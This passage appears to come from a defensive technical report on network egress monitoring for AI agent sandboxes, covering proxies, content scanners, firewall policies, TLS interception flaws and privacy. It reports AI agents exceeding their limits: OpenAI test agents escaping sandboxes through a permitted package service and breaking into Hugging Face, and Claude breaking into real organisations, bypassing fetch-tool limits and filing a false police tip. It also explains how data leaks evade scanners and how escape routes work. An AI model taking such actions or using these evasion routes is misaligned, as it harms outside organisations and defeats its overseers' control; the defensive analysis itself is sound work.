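Even a URL that names the recipient doesn't show whether the recipient should have the data. If the owner wanted the agent to report a fault to `zed`, a rule that allows only `/acme/` would block the report. AgentBouncer addresses this by comparing the request with the task, but how well that works depends on the quality of the task description and of the model that reads it.

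### Scanning the content

If the URL doesn't show whether a request is exfiltrating data, the monitor can examine the request body. Content scanning searches outgoing data for things that shouldn't leave, usually by comparing it with text patterns. On HTTPS traffic, this requires decryption. OAG, a small open-source gateway for agents, has checks for credentials and sensitive data, but according to its documentation, they can't run on connections that the gateway relays without decrypting.

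Help Net Security's *Pipelock* describes a more extensive scanner, an open-source proxy between an agent and the network. It searches for 48 credential patterns, including access tokens, financial account numbers and private keys for cryptocurrency wallets. Because software often encodes data before sending it, Pipelock also decodes several common formats, such as base64 and hexadecimal, and searches the result. It also checks for text in a path or subdomain that seems too random to be a name, limits the length of URLs, and caps the amount of data sent to each domain.

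Patterns produce false positives because many harmless strings have the same form as a secret. Pipelock reduces these with checksums. For example, the last digit of a payment card number is calculated from the others with the Luhn algorithm. Checking that digit removes about 90% of false matches on random 16-digit strings, since one in ten passes by chance. It doesn't remove the sample card numbers that developers put in test files, since those are usually made to pass.

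The test for random-looking text causes false alarms in software development. Git identifies each version of a project by a long hexadecimal string, and the URL of a page about that version often contains it. A scanner can mistake this string for a key. An operator can exempt such URLs on `code.example`, but a program could then hide a secret of similar length in the same place.

Scanners can also miss stolen source code, which contains nothing that resembles an access token unless somebody has left one in it. Connection (c), for example, sends part of the billing program to a stranger. The operator could have the scanner look for distinctive lines from the program, but the push to the owner's repository (b) contains the same lines, so the scanner would flag the agent's normal work as well. To separate the two, the rule has to check both the content and the account in the URL. For an MCP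 call, the URL is the same whoever the recipient is, so the scanner has to find the recipient in the body.

Summarising data hides it from pattern matching as thoroughly as encrypting it does. An agent that describes a confidential contract in its own words leaks the contents without repeating any of the sentences. A language model might detect the leak if it were told which facts were confidential.

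Some requests contain data that the scanner can't read. According to Help Net Security, Pipelock blocks requests that are too large, that it can't parse, or whose compressed content it can't scan. Blocking them is safer, but it may interfere with ordinary work. For example, `git push` sends changes in Git's own compressed format. A scanner that can't decode this format has to either block the push, which would prevent the agent from delivering the fix, or let it through unread.

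A scanner can enforce a cap on data volume without interpreting the data. The cap can stop somebody from copying a whole database to an unfamiliar host, but it does little to protect small secrets such as access tokens, which are often under 100 characters long.

### Judging the request before the data leaves

A correct verdict prevents a leak only if it comes before the request reaches its destination. AgentSentinel shows the problem with reviewing events afterwards. In 24 of the 340 attacks, it killed the process only after the attack had taken full effect. In 37 more, it stopped the attack after part of the damage was done. In one such case, the attacker's server received the request but not the whole body.

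ShieldNet has a similar limitation in live use. In its developers' demonstration with Claude Code, it issues a verdict after every 50 new packets, based on the latest 100 events. A private key fits in a few packets, so it could be sent out before the next verdict. ShieldNet is therefore better suited to finding a malicious tool, which the operator can then remove, than to stopping the first theft.

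AgentBouncer avoids the delay by holding the request. Its model takes about 3.3 seconds per decision, which would be far too slow if it had to approve everything. In a typical run, Joos and Pradel counted about 28,000 decisions on system calls. The model made only about eight of them, and rules and stored decisions handled the rest.

Stored decisions have a weakness with network requests. When the model approves a read-only request, it can extend its approval to every URL that begins the same way. If it had approved a whole section of a site, a later `GET` request to that section could carry a secret in its query without the model checking it. Joos and Pradel instruct the model to extend approval only when everything below the URL is equally safe, and stored decisions wrongly allowed only 2 of the 340 attacks. Of those two, the one they describe in detail involved a file.

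Blocking also makes false positives more disruptive, because each one interrupts the agent instead of adding a line to a log. AgentBouncer denied something in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of harmless calls failed as a result. Most of the needless denials in the attack runs were for a file of usernames that commands such as `ls` read but don't need. Denying network requests would probably cause failures more often, because an installer, for example, can't continue without the package it needs to download.

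People are slower than either system. In the calculation for 10,000 tools, ShieldNet with decryption raises about 318 alarms. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each would need 53 hours. Without decryption, there would be almost 9,000 alarms, which would take about 1,500 hours. An analyst can investigate the shorter list and have the malicious tools removed, but can't approve an agent's requests one by one while it works. An operator who wants to stop a leak in progress has to let software decide, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

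## Using port-level rules and inspection together

A proxy that checks each request can stop a leak only if every request goes through it. A program can bypass the proxy by connecting directly to the internet, and the proxy can't prevent this. A port-level rule can prevent it by blocking every connection out of the sandbox except those to the proxy.

The firewall needs the proxy just as much. It can detect only that permitted traffic goes to the proxy, so it treats the push to the owner's repository (b) and the post to a stranger's (c) alike. simedw similarly points out that a firewall that allows `api.anthropic.com` on port 443 allows calls to any of Anthropic's models, for any purpose and with anyone's key.

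### Building the policy in order

The operator should start with the firewall, because a gap there lets traffic bypass the proxy and all its rules. By default, the firewall should block all traffic leaving the sandbox, including UDP, ICMP and IPv6. simedw turns IPv6 off because IPv4 firewall rules don't apply to it. The firewall must also run where code in the sandbox can't change it.

The first exception is the proxy's address and port. simedw needed a separate rule for connections from the sandbox to its host computer, because Linux doesn't check them against the rules for traffic to other machines. Without the separate rule, an agent could reach any service on the host.

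The right DNS rules depend on the type of proxy. With an explicit proxy, the operator can write the proxy's address into a file in the sandbox and block all DNS lookups from the sandbox, because the proxy resolves every other name. simedw's proxy connects to the same address it checked, so a name can't resolve to a different address after the check. With a transparent proxy, programs in the sandbox need DNS, so the firewall should allow lookups only through the operator's resolver, which should answer only for names on the allowlist.

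Because simedw's system refuses all connections to services that don't use HTTP, it would break the database connection (e). An operator who needs the database can permit its address and port. Because the proxy doesn't read this connection, the agent's database account should have only the rights the task requires, and the database should keep its own log of queries.

The last step is to write rules for requests in the proxy. For the bug-fixing task, the whole policy might look like this:

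```
Firewall
  allow   TCP to 10.0.0.2:8080     (the proxy)
  allow   TCP to 10.0.9.15:5432    (db.example)
  refuse  everything else, and log it

Proxy
  allow   GET   packages.example/*              URL up to 300 bytes
  allow   GET   code.example/acme/billing/issues
  allow   GET   code.example/acme/billing/info/refs
  allow   POST  code.example/acme/billing/git-receive-pack

body up to 1 MB
  refuse  everything else, and log it
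```

The last two permitted requests make up a push. The size limits restrict how much data a program could hide in a package URL or a push, but an access token would fit within either limit.

### Five connections, four policies

The table compares four policies on the five connections. Port-level rules alone permit connections to port 443 at any address, because a list of addresses for public websites soon goes out of date. The other three policies add a proxy, and the firewall permits connections only to the proxy and the database.

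| Connection | Port-level rules alone | Hostname filter | URL inspection | URL and content inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Package download | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| (b) Push to the owner's repository | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow, unless the scanner finds a secret |
| (c) Post to a stranger's repository | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| (d) Telemetry to an unknown host | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
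| (e) Database on port 5432 | Allow | Allow, by address and port | Allow, by address and port | Allow, by address and port |

The monitor can refuse (d) from the hostname alone and (c) from the path. Inspecting the content changes a decision only if the agent has put a secret in its push. Content inspection would matter more if the owner let the agent report faults to `zed`, because the path rule would then have to allow (c), and only the body would show whether the agent had pasted in part of the billing program.

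Refusing (d) may be a mistake, since the telemetry could be harmless, but the agent can probably finish its work without sending it. Wrongly refusing (a) would stop the work altogether.

### Recording first, then blocking

Operators rarely know at first which requests an agent needs, so they commonly start by logging policy violations without blocking the traffic, and switch to blocking later.

Imam (2026), in *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress*, shows how to restrict an agent's connections by hostname in Microsoft Foundry, a service for building and running agents. The example agent checks invoices and needs two outside services, one for payments and one for vendors. The policy lists both hostnames and denies everything else by default. It starts in Audit mode, where the operator observes the agent's calls. In Enforced mode, Foundry blocks unapproved destinations.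 Imam recommends testing one permitted call and one that the policy should deny, because a successful call doesn't show that the block works.

The policy file sets the mode for outbound traffic to `Audit`, but it also contains the settings `Blocking` and `Deny`, so an operator who noticed only those two might think the agent was already restricted. Foundry also permits the connections its own platform requires, regardless of the policy. As of September 2026, the feature was a preview that Microsoft did not intend for production use.

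Before a recording becomes an allowlist, someone has to check which program made each request and what the task needed it for. If the operator records the bug-fixing agent for a week and then approves every destination in the log, the list will include `metrics.example` and the stranger's repository, and will permanently permit the leak that was recorded. How often a destination appears doesn't help much in deciding whether to approve it, since telemetry may be the most frequent entry.

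The rules in Imam's example match only hostnames. To write path rules like those above, the operator needs a log of methods and URLs from a decrypting proxy. The recording should also cover every kind of task, because a monthly job that it missed will fail the first time it runs under enforcement. Recording mode doesn't block anything, so the operator should use test accounts and invented data until enforcement is on.

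OpenShell reverses the order for destinations. According to NVIDIA's *Which AI agent runtime blocks all outbound network connections by default* (2026), it refuses every destination that the policy doesn't list and logs each refusal. The operator can extend the policy while the sandbox is running. This is safer than recording first but slower to set up, since an agent that can't download its first package never requests the second. The log omits anything the agent sends to a permitted host, so it can't be the complete record of exfiltration attempts that NVIDIA calls it.

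### What each log adds to an investigation

Suppose the operator learns a week later that the agent posted part of the billing program to `zed`. The proxy's log entry doesn't show why, but the agent's transcript may, because it records the agent's commands and stated reasons. If no command in the transcript accounts for the request, a malicious dependency may have sent it without the model's involvement.

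The firewall's log shows whether anything in the sandbox also tried to bypass the proxy. A few blocked connections may come from programs that ignore proxy settings, but attempts to reach hundreds of addresses suggest a scan. DNS logs add the names that programs looked up, including those the resolver refused, so they can reveal an intended destination even if no connection followed.

An operator can also compare the logs. A second firewall on the internet side of the proxy can count the bytes the proxy sends. If the count is much higher than expected from the proxy's own log, somebody may be using the proxy in a way it doesn't record.

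All of this requires a way to match entries from different logs. simedw gives each agent run its own network segment and proxy token, so a monitor can trace firewall and proxy entries to the run that produced them.

### OpenAI: the escape through a permitted service

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks left their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report describe how. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages it fetched over its own internet connection. The agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet through it.

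On 9 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls still enforced the rule against direct connections, which suggests they ran somewhere the agent couldn't alter. The agent then got out through Artifactory.

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) concludes that if an agent can take over a service on the allowlist, it can reach whatever that service can reach. GitLab recommends blocking the parts of a package service that downloads never use, such as its administration functions, and limiting the service's own outbound connections to the registries it needs. The first measure is a URL rule, and the second is a destination rule applied to the service's outbound connections.

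Blocking known weak points did not work for long at OpenAI. On 5 and 6 July, after the agents' activity made Artifactory unavailable, OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents had internet access again on 8 July. Allowing only listed paths would have been stricter, but it would still have failed if the download function itself had a flaw.

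The report also shows the difference between recording traffic and blocking it. Some of OpenAI's research workloads could fetch web content through a service called WebCache. On 26 May, agents used it to write to Hugging Face with access tokens they had found online. OpenAI's timeline gives the minute of the first write, so a detailed record apparently existed. A rule allowing only `GET` requests to Hugging Face would probably have stopped the write. OpenAI has found no link between this activity and the July break-in.

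People at OpenAI saw several warnings before July. An internal team observed disallowed internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many ports to find open ones. Responders traced the sweep to a hacking evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. When the outage came a week later, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the agents' message board.

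Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI puts it more mildly, saying that with hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Either way, more detailed traffic logs would not have solved the problem on 27 June, because a port sweep is visible without decryption and the responders correctly identified its source.

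OpenAI says it is adding two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk code, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster. It also plans to monitor approved connections for intrusion, exfiltration and unusual volumes of data. This is close to the combined policy described here, but adds a second barrier in case the first fails.

The filter can also have flaws. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that a flaw in the network filter of Vercel Sandbox, a product for running code in isolation, could let agents send data to destinations outside the allowlist. AIR, the security startup that found the flaw, said the sandbox never contacted the unauthorised server directly, so nothing looked wrong from inside it. By 13 October, AIR had seen no evidence of exploitation, and Vercel had told AIR it needed time to find a fix.

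### Anthropic: an open path and a false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in a partner company's test environment where outbound traffic was not refused by default. Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the machines connected. Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations, which it at first took to be part of the exercise.

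In one run, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets. Port-level rules could have prevented this, and a port-level log could have revealed it. If a sandbox should have no outside traffic, a single outside connection shows that something is wrong, without a detector to interpret it. Anthropic says that checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It adds that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, which suggests that the evidence was available but nobody had examined it closely enough.

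Refusing connections by default is less useful when the task requires the open web. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The operator of such a test has to rely on rules about what the agent may do at each site.

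The same applies to some of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data behind an access token or a fee. It also got around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and gives few details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the systems involved.

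More details are public about one case. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a homicide. The model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, and it left the name and contact fields empty.

No port-level rule could have separated this tip from ordinary browsing. A hostname filter would have stopped it only if the filter limited the agent to a short list of sites. With a decrypting proxy, the operator could let the agent read any site but send `POST` requests only to approved ones. If the form used `POST`, as forms that submit information usually do, this rule would have blocked the tip without the proxy having to recognise the text as false. It would also break harmless searches and other services that use `POST`, so a research agent would need a longer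 list of approved sites.

### How long the requests went unnoticed

The companies' reports and the press coverage give dates for several incidents.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uses exposed access keys | 15 May | 25 May | 10 days |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Claude's first three break-ins | Earliest in April | 24 July | Up to about 3 months |
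| Claude's fourth break-in | January | After the July review | About 6 months or more |
| Claude's false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

The access-key case comes from Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report on six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September. The dates of the police tip come from the police, as reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

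Outside news helped lead to several of these discoveries. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an unrelated security alert led OpenAI's staff to connect its agents to the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its agents' involvement on 21 July. That prompted Anthropic to review the transcripts of 141,006 test runs, and it found its first three cases within two days. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either.

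Even a large review can miss incidents. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, Anthropic's first scan left out a separate batch of transcripts, and the company found the fourth case only when it widened the search. Anthropic has since given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reported another case in September, in which an outside group called Nightingale Collective found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a small German wiki. OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved.

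Both companies responded partly by reducing network access. Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern. Mediafax reports that OpenAI turned off live internet access during training after agents uploaded files to public services without permission. These measures work without anyone reading logs, but they rule out tests and tasks that need the live web.

OpenAI is also trying to shorten the delay. It has expanded a system that monitors its models' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

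That estimate is OpenAI's own, and the margin depends on the days the agents spent preparing. The theft itself was faster, with a Hugging Face server first disclosing internal settings to an agent at 04:38 on 11 July and working credentials on the agents' message board by 05:04. An alert at that stage could have arrived on schedule and still been too late, so stopping that step would have required blocking the request automatically.

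## Security weaknesses that an intercepting proxy adds

An intercepting proxy takes the server's place in the TLS connection, so the agent's programs can no longer verify the real server's identity. When `curl` downloads the package in connection (a), it receives only the proxy's certificate, which looks the same whether the proxy reached the real registry or an impostor.

Suppose an attacker controls a router between the proxy and the registry, and answers with a self-signed certificate. Without interception, `curl` would refuse the connection. A proxy that doesn't check certificates accepts the attacker's certificate, gives `curl` a valid-looking one and delivers whatever package the attacker supplies, which the agent then installs. If the proxy inserts credentials, it also sends the attacker the real token.

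The attacker has to be on the network path between the proxy and the destination server, or redirect the proxy's DNS lookups, which is probably harder in a data centre than on public Wi-Fi. But a single proxy may serve hundreds of sandboxes, so one successful attack could affect them all.

### What can go wrong inside the proxy

The most direct weakness is failing to check server certificates. Waked, Mannan and Youssef (2018), in *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances*, tested 13 corporate products with 32 certificate tests. Four products did not check certificates at all by default. Two of these, from Endian and Comodo, were installed with a checkbox for accepting every certificate already ticked. Unticking it made Endian's product check certificates, but not Comodo's.

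A proxy can also hide a weakness that the client would have caught. Sophos's product accepted server certificates that a modern browser would have refused, with 512-bit RSA keys short enough for an attacker to break. It then gave the client a new certificate with a 2048-bit key. Three other products did the same.

The proxy's connection to the server can also use weak encryption, even when the server's certificate is valid. The proxy chooses which protocol versions and ciphers to offer, and the client can't see which ones are used. Ten of the 13 products showed the client a TLS 1.2 connection even when the server was using TLS 1.0. Five offered the RC4 cipher, which had known flaws and which browsers had already dropped.

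The CA's private key needs protection too, since anyone who has it can make a certificate for any website, and the sandbox's programs will accept that certificate. Waked and colleagues found three products that each used the same key in every copy, so an attacker could extract it from a trial version. The manual for one of them incorrectly said that the product generated its key during installation. Eight products stored their key unencrypted, and six of those let any account on the machine read it. Trend Micro encrypted its key, but the researchers guessed the passphrase, "trend".

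To use a stolen key, a thief normally also needs to be between the sandbox and the proxy. Four of the products removed that requirement because they accepted certificates signed by their own CA when outside servers presented them. The thief could then impersonate a website to the proxy from anywhere on the path between the proxy and the site.

The proxy's own code can also have flaws. It has to parse certificates, headers and compressed data from every server the agent contacts, any of which may be hostile. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma et al., 2017) gives the example of Avast's antivirus software, which also intercepted TLS. Researchers had disclosed ten vulnerabilities in it within eight months, one of which let an attacker run code using a specially crafted certificate.

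An attack on the proxy can also come from an agent inside the sandbox. OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting flaws in Artifactory, a service they had permission to use. Agents are also allowed to connect to an intercepting proxy, which may hold the CA key, the real credentials and the decrypted traffic of other sandboxes. A proxy that only filters hostnames can have flaws too, but it parses less data and holds much less that an attacker could steal.

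### The 2017 study of eight billion connections

Durumeric and colleagues measured how often interception happened and how it affected security. They looked for the mismatch described earlier between the browser named in the HTTP headers and the ClientHello. For example, none of the four main browsers had ever supported the Heartbeat TLS extension, so a connection whose headers named Chrome but whose ClientHello offered Heartbeat had passed through something else. About 82% of the intercepted connections could be identified this way.

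The researchers applied the method to 7.75 billion handshakes from 2015 and 2016 at three places: Mozilla's update servers for Firefox, a group of shopping sites, and Cloudflare's network. The update servers were the cleanest source, because almost nothing except Firefox contacts them. The initial estimate from Cloudflare's data, the messiest of the three, was an interception rate of 31%, partly because automated programs were posing as browsers. Restricting the analysis to large US networks that mainly serve ordinary users lowered the estimate to 10.9%.

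To measure the effect on security, they graded the handshake that the user's browser would have sent and the one that actually reached the server. They also installed 12 corporate interception products and graded them on the same scale, with default settings:

| Grade | Meaning | Corporate products |
|---|---|---|
| A | Equivalent to a modern browser | Blue Coat |
| B | Not ideal, but not open to known attacks | None |
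| C | Open to a known attack, or offers RC4 | Barracuda, Forcepoint, Fortinet, Juniper, Sophos, Untangle |
| F | An attacker on the path could intercept and decrypt the connection | A10, Check Point, Cisco, Microsoft, WebTitan |

The products graded F had different faults. Microsoft's did not check certificates, WebTitan's check was broken, and Check Point's accepted expired certificates. A10's and Cisco's offered "export-grade" ciphers, which are weak enough for an attacker to break. Blue Coat's product got an A because it copied the client's list of ciphers, but even it lacked some protections that browsers add to TLS, such as the lists of revoked certificates built into Chrome and Firefox.

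The next table shows the results for real traffic. The last three columns are shares of the intercepted connections, and "severely broken" means a grade of F.

| Where measured | Intercepted | Less secure | Severely broken | More secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| Shopping sites | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| Shopping sites, network proxies only | n/a | 62.3% | 58.1% | 0.9% |
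| Cloudflare, US | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most relevant to an operator's proxy because it covers connections whose headers showed they had passed through a network proxy. The other rows include a lot of antivirus software. In the Firefox data, nearly half of the intercepted connections came from unidentified software on Android phones, mostly on mobile carriers' networks.

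The paper's introduction gives 97%, 32% and 54% as the shares of intercepted connections that became less secure at the three places, which doesn't match the paper's results. *Understanding the prevalence of web traffic interception*, a summary by Bursztein, one of the researchers, gives 62.3% for the shopping sites as a whole, but that figure applies only to the network proxies.

### Later measurements and official guidance

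No later study of comparable scale appears to have graded the security of intercepted connections, though later work covers parts of the question. The 2017 percentages are therefore evidence about the products of a decade ago.

Waked and colleagues retested several of the same products and found that reporting the flaws had done little to improve their security. Sophos had removed RC4, and Microsoft's product now checked certificates, but some products had become worse. For example, Cisco's newer version accepted expired intermediate certificates that the previous version had rejected.

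Interception remained common. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found 42.75 million intercepted connections on a university network between September 2020 and August 2021, as reported in *Inside Certificate Chains Beyond Public Issuers*. They traced these to 80 certificate issuers, and security and networking vendors accounted for about 95% of the connections. They did not examine how well the proxies protected the traffic on the way to the server. *Monsters in the Middleboxes*, by Fisher and Valenta, describes two tools that Cloudflare released for detecting interception.

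US agencies have warned about these risks without telling companies to stop inspecting traffic. Pindrop reports that after the 2017 study, US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, warned that many inspection products did not correctly verify certificate chains. In November 2019, the National Security Agency published an advisory on the risks of TLS inspection and how to reduce them. CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019) encouraged administrators to read the advisory alongside CISA's own alert on the subject. Fidelis Security, a vendor, cites a September 2025 publication from NIST, the US standards agency, on how TLS 1.3 conflicts with older methods of passive monitoring.

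### Which weaknesses carry over to agent sandboxes

The closest evidence for agents is in *On the Evaluation of X.509 Certificate Processing in Transport Layer Security Interceptors* (Berbecaru, Sisinni and Simone, 2024), which reports 49 certificate tests on 2022 versions of mitmproxy, Squid (another widely used open-source proxy) and two antivirus products. Some of the agent systems described earlier are built on mitmproxy. Both proxies rejected self-signed certificates, certificates from unknown CAs and certificates for the wrong website, so neither had the worst fault of the older corporate products.

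Both proxies accepted revoked certificates, which a CA has cancelled before they expire, perhaps because somebody stole the site's private key. A browser behind such a proxy loses the protection of its built-in revocation lists, but a command-line program may lose nothing because, as Berbecaru and colleagues note, ordinary TLS software often skips this check too.

A proxy that checks certificates properly can improve an agent's security. An agent that gets a certificate error may turn off certificate checking in `curl`. Behind such a proxy, this turns off only the check on the proxy's own certificate, and the proxy still refuses to connect to an impostor server. The improvement disappears if the operator responds to the same error by turning off the proxy's check, which would affect every sandbox that uses the proxy.

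Weak ciphers should be less of a problem now in proxies that operators keep up to date, because OpenSSL had already decided to remove the known-broken ones by the time of the 2017 study. Bursztein points out that interception products lack the automatic updates that browsers have, and so does a proxy in a container image that nobody rebuilds. Copying the client's ciphers worked well for Blue Coat, but it suits agents less well because it would let code in the sandbox choose weak encryption. A fixed list of modern ciphers is safer.

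The risk from a stolen CA key depends on how many machines trust the CA and for how long. If each sandbox has its own temporary CA, as in Cloudflare's product, a stolen key works against only one sandbox, and only until that sandbox shuts down. If all sandboxes share one CA, a stolen key works against all of them. If developers also install the CA on their laptops to test the setup, the thief could impersonate any website to those laptops on any network.

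A proxy's CA can remain dangerous after the operator stops using the proxy. According to Berbecaru and colleagues, interception products' CA certificates can be valid for around ten years and stay in the client's trust store when the product stops working. Deleting a sandbox also deletes its trust store, but an image or laptop that contains the CA still trusts it.

Neither a modern TLS library nor a temporary CA fixes flaws in the proxy's parsing code. The operator can limit the damage by running a separate proxy for each sandbox or customer, giving it only the credentials the task needs, and restricting its outbound connections, as GitLab recommends for package services.

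### A short test for the proxy

Durumeric and colleagues advise administrators to check their proxies with public test sites. The site badssl.com serves pages with faulty certificates, while howsmyssl.com and Qualys's client test show the encryption that a client offers or, if the client is behind an intercepting proxy, the encryption that the proxy offers.

To avoid misleading results, the operator has to add the test sites to the allowlist temporarily, or the proxy will block them regardless of their certificates. Some of the tests use unusual ports, so the proxy must intercept those as well. Before testing, Waked and colleagues confirmed that Firefox rejected each of their faulty certificates, and an operator can do the same from a machine outside the proxy. They also found two products that cached certificates and ignored later changes, so each test should use a different hostname.

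The operator runs the first five checks from inside the sandbox. The `-k` option turns off `curl`'s own certificate check, so any refusal must come from the proxy.

| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Fetch an ordinary HTTPS page with `curl -v` | The page arrives, and the certificate's issuer is the operator's CA. A public issuer means the proxy isn't decrypting the connection. |
| With `curl -k`, fetch pages whose certificates are expired, self-signed, for the wrong host or from an unknown CA | The proxy returns an error or breaks the connection each time. If the page arrives, the proxy has accepted a bad certificate. |
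| With `curl -k`, fetch a page with a revoked certificate | Ideally an error. The 2022 versions of mitmproxy and Squid would deliver the page. |
| Fetch howsmyssl.com's report | TLS 1.2 or 1.3, with no RC4, DES, 3DES or export-grade ciphers |
| Connect to a server that supports only TLS 1.0 | The connection fails. |
| Set up an outside server with a certificate signed by the proxy's own CA, and connect through the proxy | The proxy refuses the server. |
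| Compare the CA fingerprints of two sandboxes, or of two fresh installations if the sandboxes share a CA | They differ. |
| Try to read the CA's private key from the sandbox, and from an ordinary account on the proxy's machine | Both attempts fail. |
| After removing the proxy, search the images and machines that used it for its CA certificate | The certificate is gone. |

If the proxy accepts an expired or self-signed certificate, the operator should stop using it until they fix the problem. Accepting a revoked certificate is less urgent, especially if the sandbox's programs wouldn't have checked for revocation themselves. The operator should repeat the test after every update, since the newer version of Cisco's product failed checks that the older one passed.

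## Privacy: what the inspector learns and about whom

A proxy that passes these tests still reads everything it decrypts, and anyone with access to its logs can read whatever it records. How much that matters depends on whose data the agent handles.

### What a decrypting proxy can record

The agent's calls to its language model usually reveal the most to an inspector. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, a relay between an agent and its model provider has access to the user's prompts, the outputs of the agent's tools, any credentials in the traffic and the tool calls that the model returns. Many model services keep no memory between calls, so the agent's software resends the conversation with each call. A single request late in a session may contain every message the user has typed and much of what the agent has read. An operator can keep these calls away from the sandbox's proxy by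 running the model-calling software outside the sandbox.

Request headers contain access tokens and session cookies. A website gives a browser a session cookie after login, and anyone who copies it can often act as that user until it expires. Request bodies contain the documents an agent uploads and the forms it fills in. Responses may contain emails or medical records.

Sometimes the URL is enough. This one is invented:

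```
https://search.example/results?q=dismissed+during+chemotherapy+can+i+claim
```

Anyone who reads this URL in a log will guess that somebody lost their job during cancer treatment and is considering legal action. The operator can probably tell who that person is, because the token that links each request to an agent run also links it to whoever started the run. A hostname log would show only `search.example`, although a hostname such as `oncology-clinic.example` would by itself suggest cancer treatment.

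The user may not know that the search took place. For example, they might have attached a medical letter and asked for help writing to their employer, and the agent put the illness into the query. Someone reading the log could also wrongly assume that the user is ill, when the user is an employment lawyer writing about a client.

### Whose privacy is at stake

Much of an agent's traffic is about people, so inspecting it can harm them even if the agent, as software, has no privacy of its own. The agent's lack of privacy is therefore not enough to justify inspecting everything.

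TLS inspection most obviously exposes the user's data, but it also exposes data about third parties, who have less say over it. A customer whose address appears in a bug report, or a friend whose email the agent summarises, has no dealings with the proxy's operator and will probably never learn of the inspection.

Intercepting the traffic of a whole machine, rather than just the sandbox, can also affect colleagues who use it. Mondaq's *Data Processing At Work Under The Spotlight* notes that a TLS inspection appliance can record and analyse everything an employee does online. Limiting interception to the sandbox protects the machine's other users, and the operator still sees everything the agent sends from there.

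The traffic also contains the operator's own source code and business plans, and if the proxy is a cloud service, the vendor's staff may be able to read them.

The table compares three common uses of agents.

| | Test sandbox with synthetic data | Company's coding agent | Assistant logged in to a person's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in the traffic | Invented records and test credentials | Source code, employees' prompts, customer details in bug reports | Mail, calendar, bank and health pages, session cookies |
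| People affected | Nobody, as long as the agent stays inside | Employees, customers and the company | The user and everyone who writes to them |
| Case for recording full requests | Strong | Limited to what the security task needs | Weak |

Inspection harms nobody while an agent stays inside the test sandbox, but it can expose outsiders' data if the agent gets out. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's test agents obtained working credentials for real systems, so a full recording of their traffic from then on would have contained another company's secrets.

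With a coding agent, the main risk to employees is that the company uses the log for another purpose. The log shows when each developer starts work and which problems they need help with, so a manager could use it to judge their performance.

The argument is weakest for the personal assistant. A complete recording of its traffic would contain much of the user's private life, along with cookies that give access to their accounts. But the assistant can also do a lot of damage, for example by sending a bank transfer or forwarding a mailbox, so the user has good reason to want some kind of monitoring.

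### Sealing the proxy in protected hardware

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* aims to keep an intermediary's operator from reading the traffic that passes through it. It covers model routers, which forward agents' requests to several model providers and see the same model traffic as an intercepting proxy.

The paper treats the router's operator as the attacker, who can do four things:

- change a shell command in the model's reply, so that the agent runs the attacker's code
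- replace a package name in an install command with that of a malicious look-alike
- make these changes only in certain circumstances, such as after a set number of requests, so that an auditor's tests find nothing
- copy credentials from the traffic without changing it

An inspection proxy that decrypts an agent's model calls could also do all of these things. A dishonest administrator of the proxy could control what the agent does as well as learn secrets.

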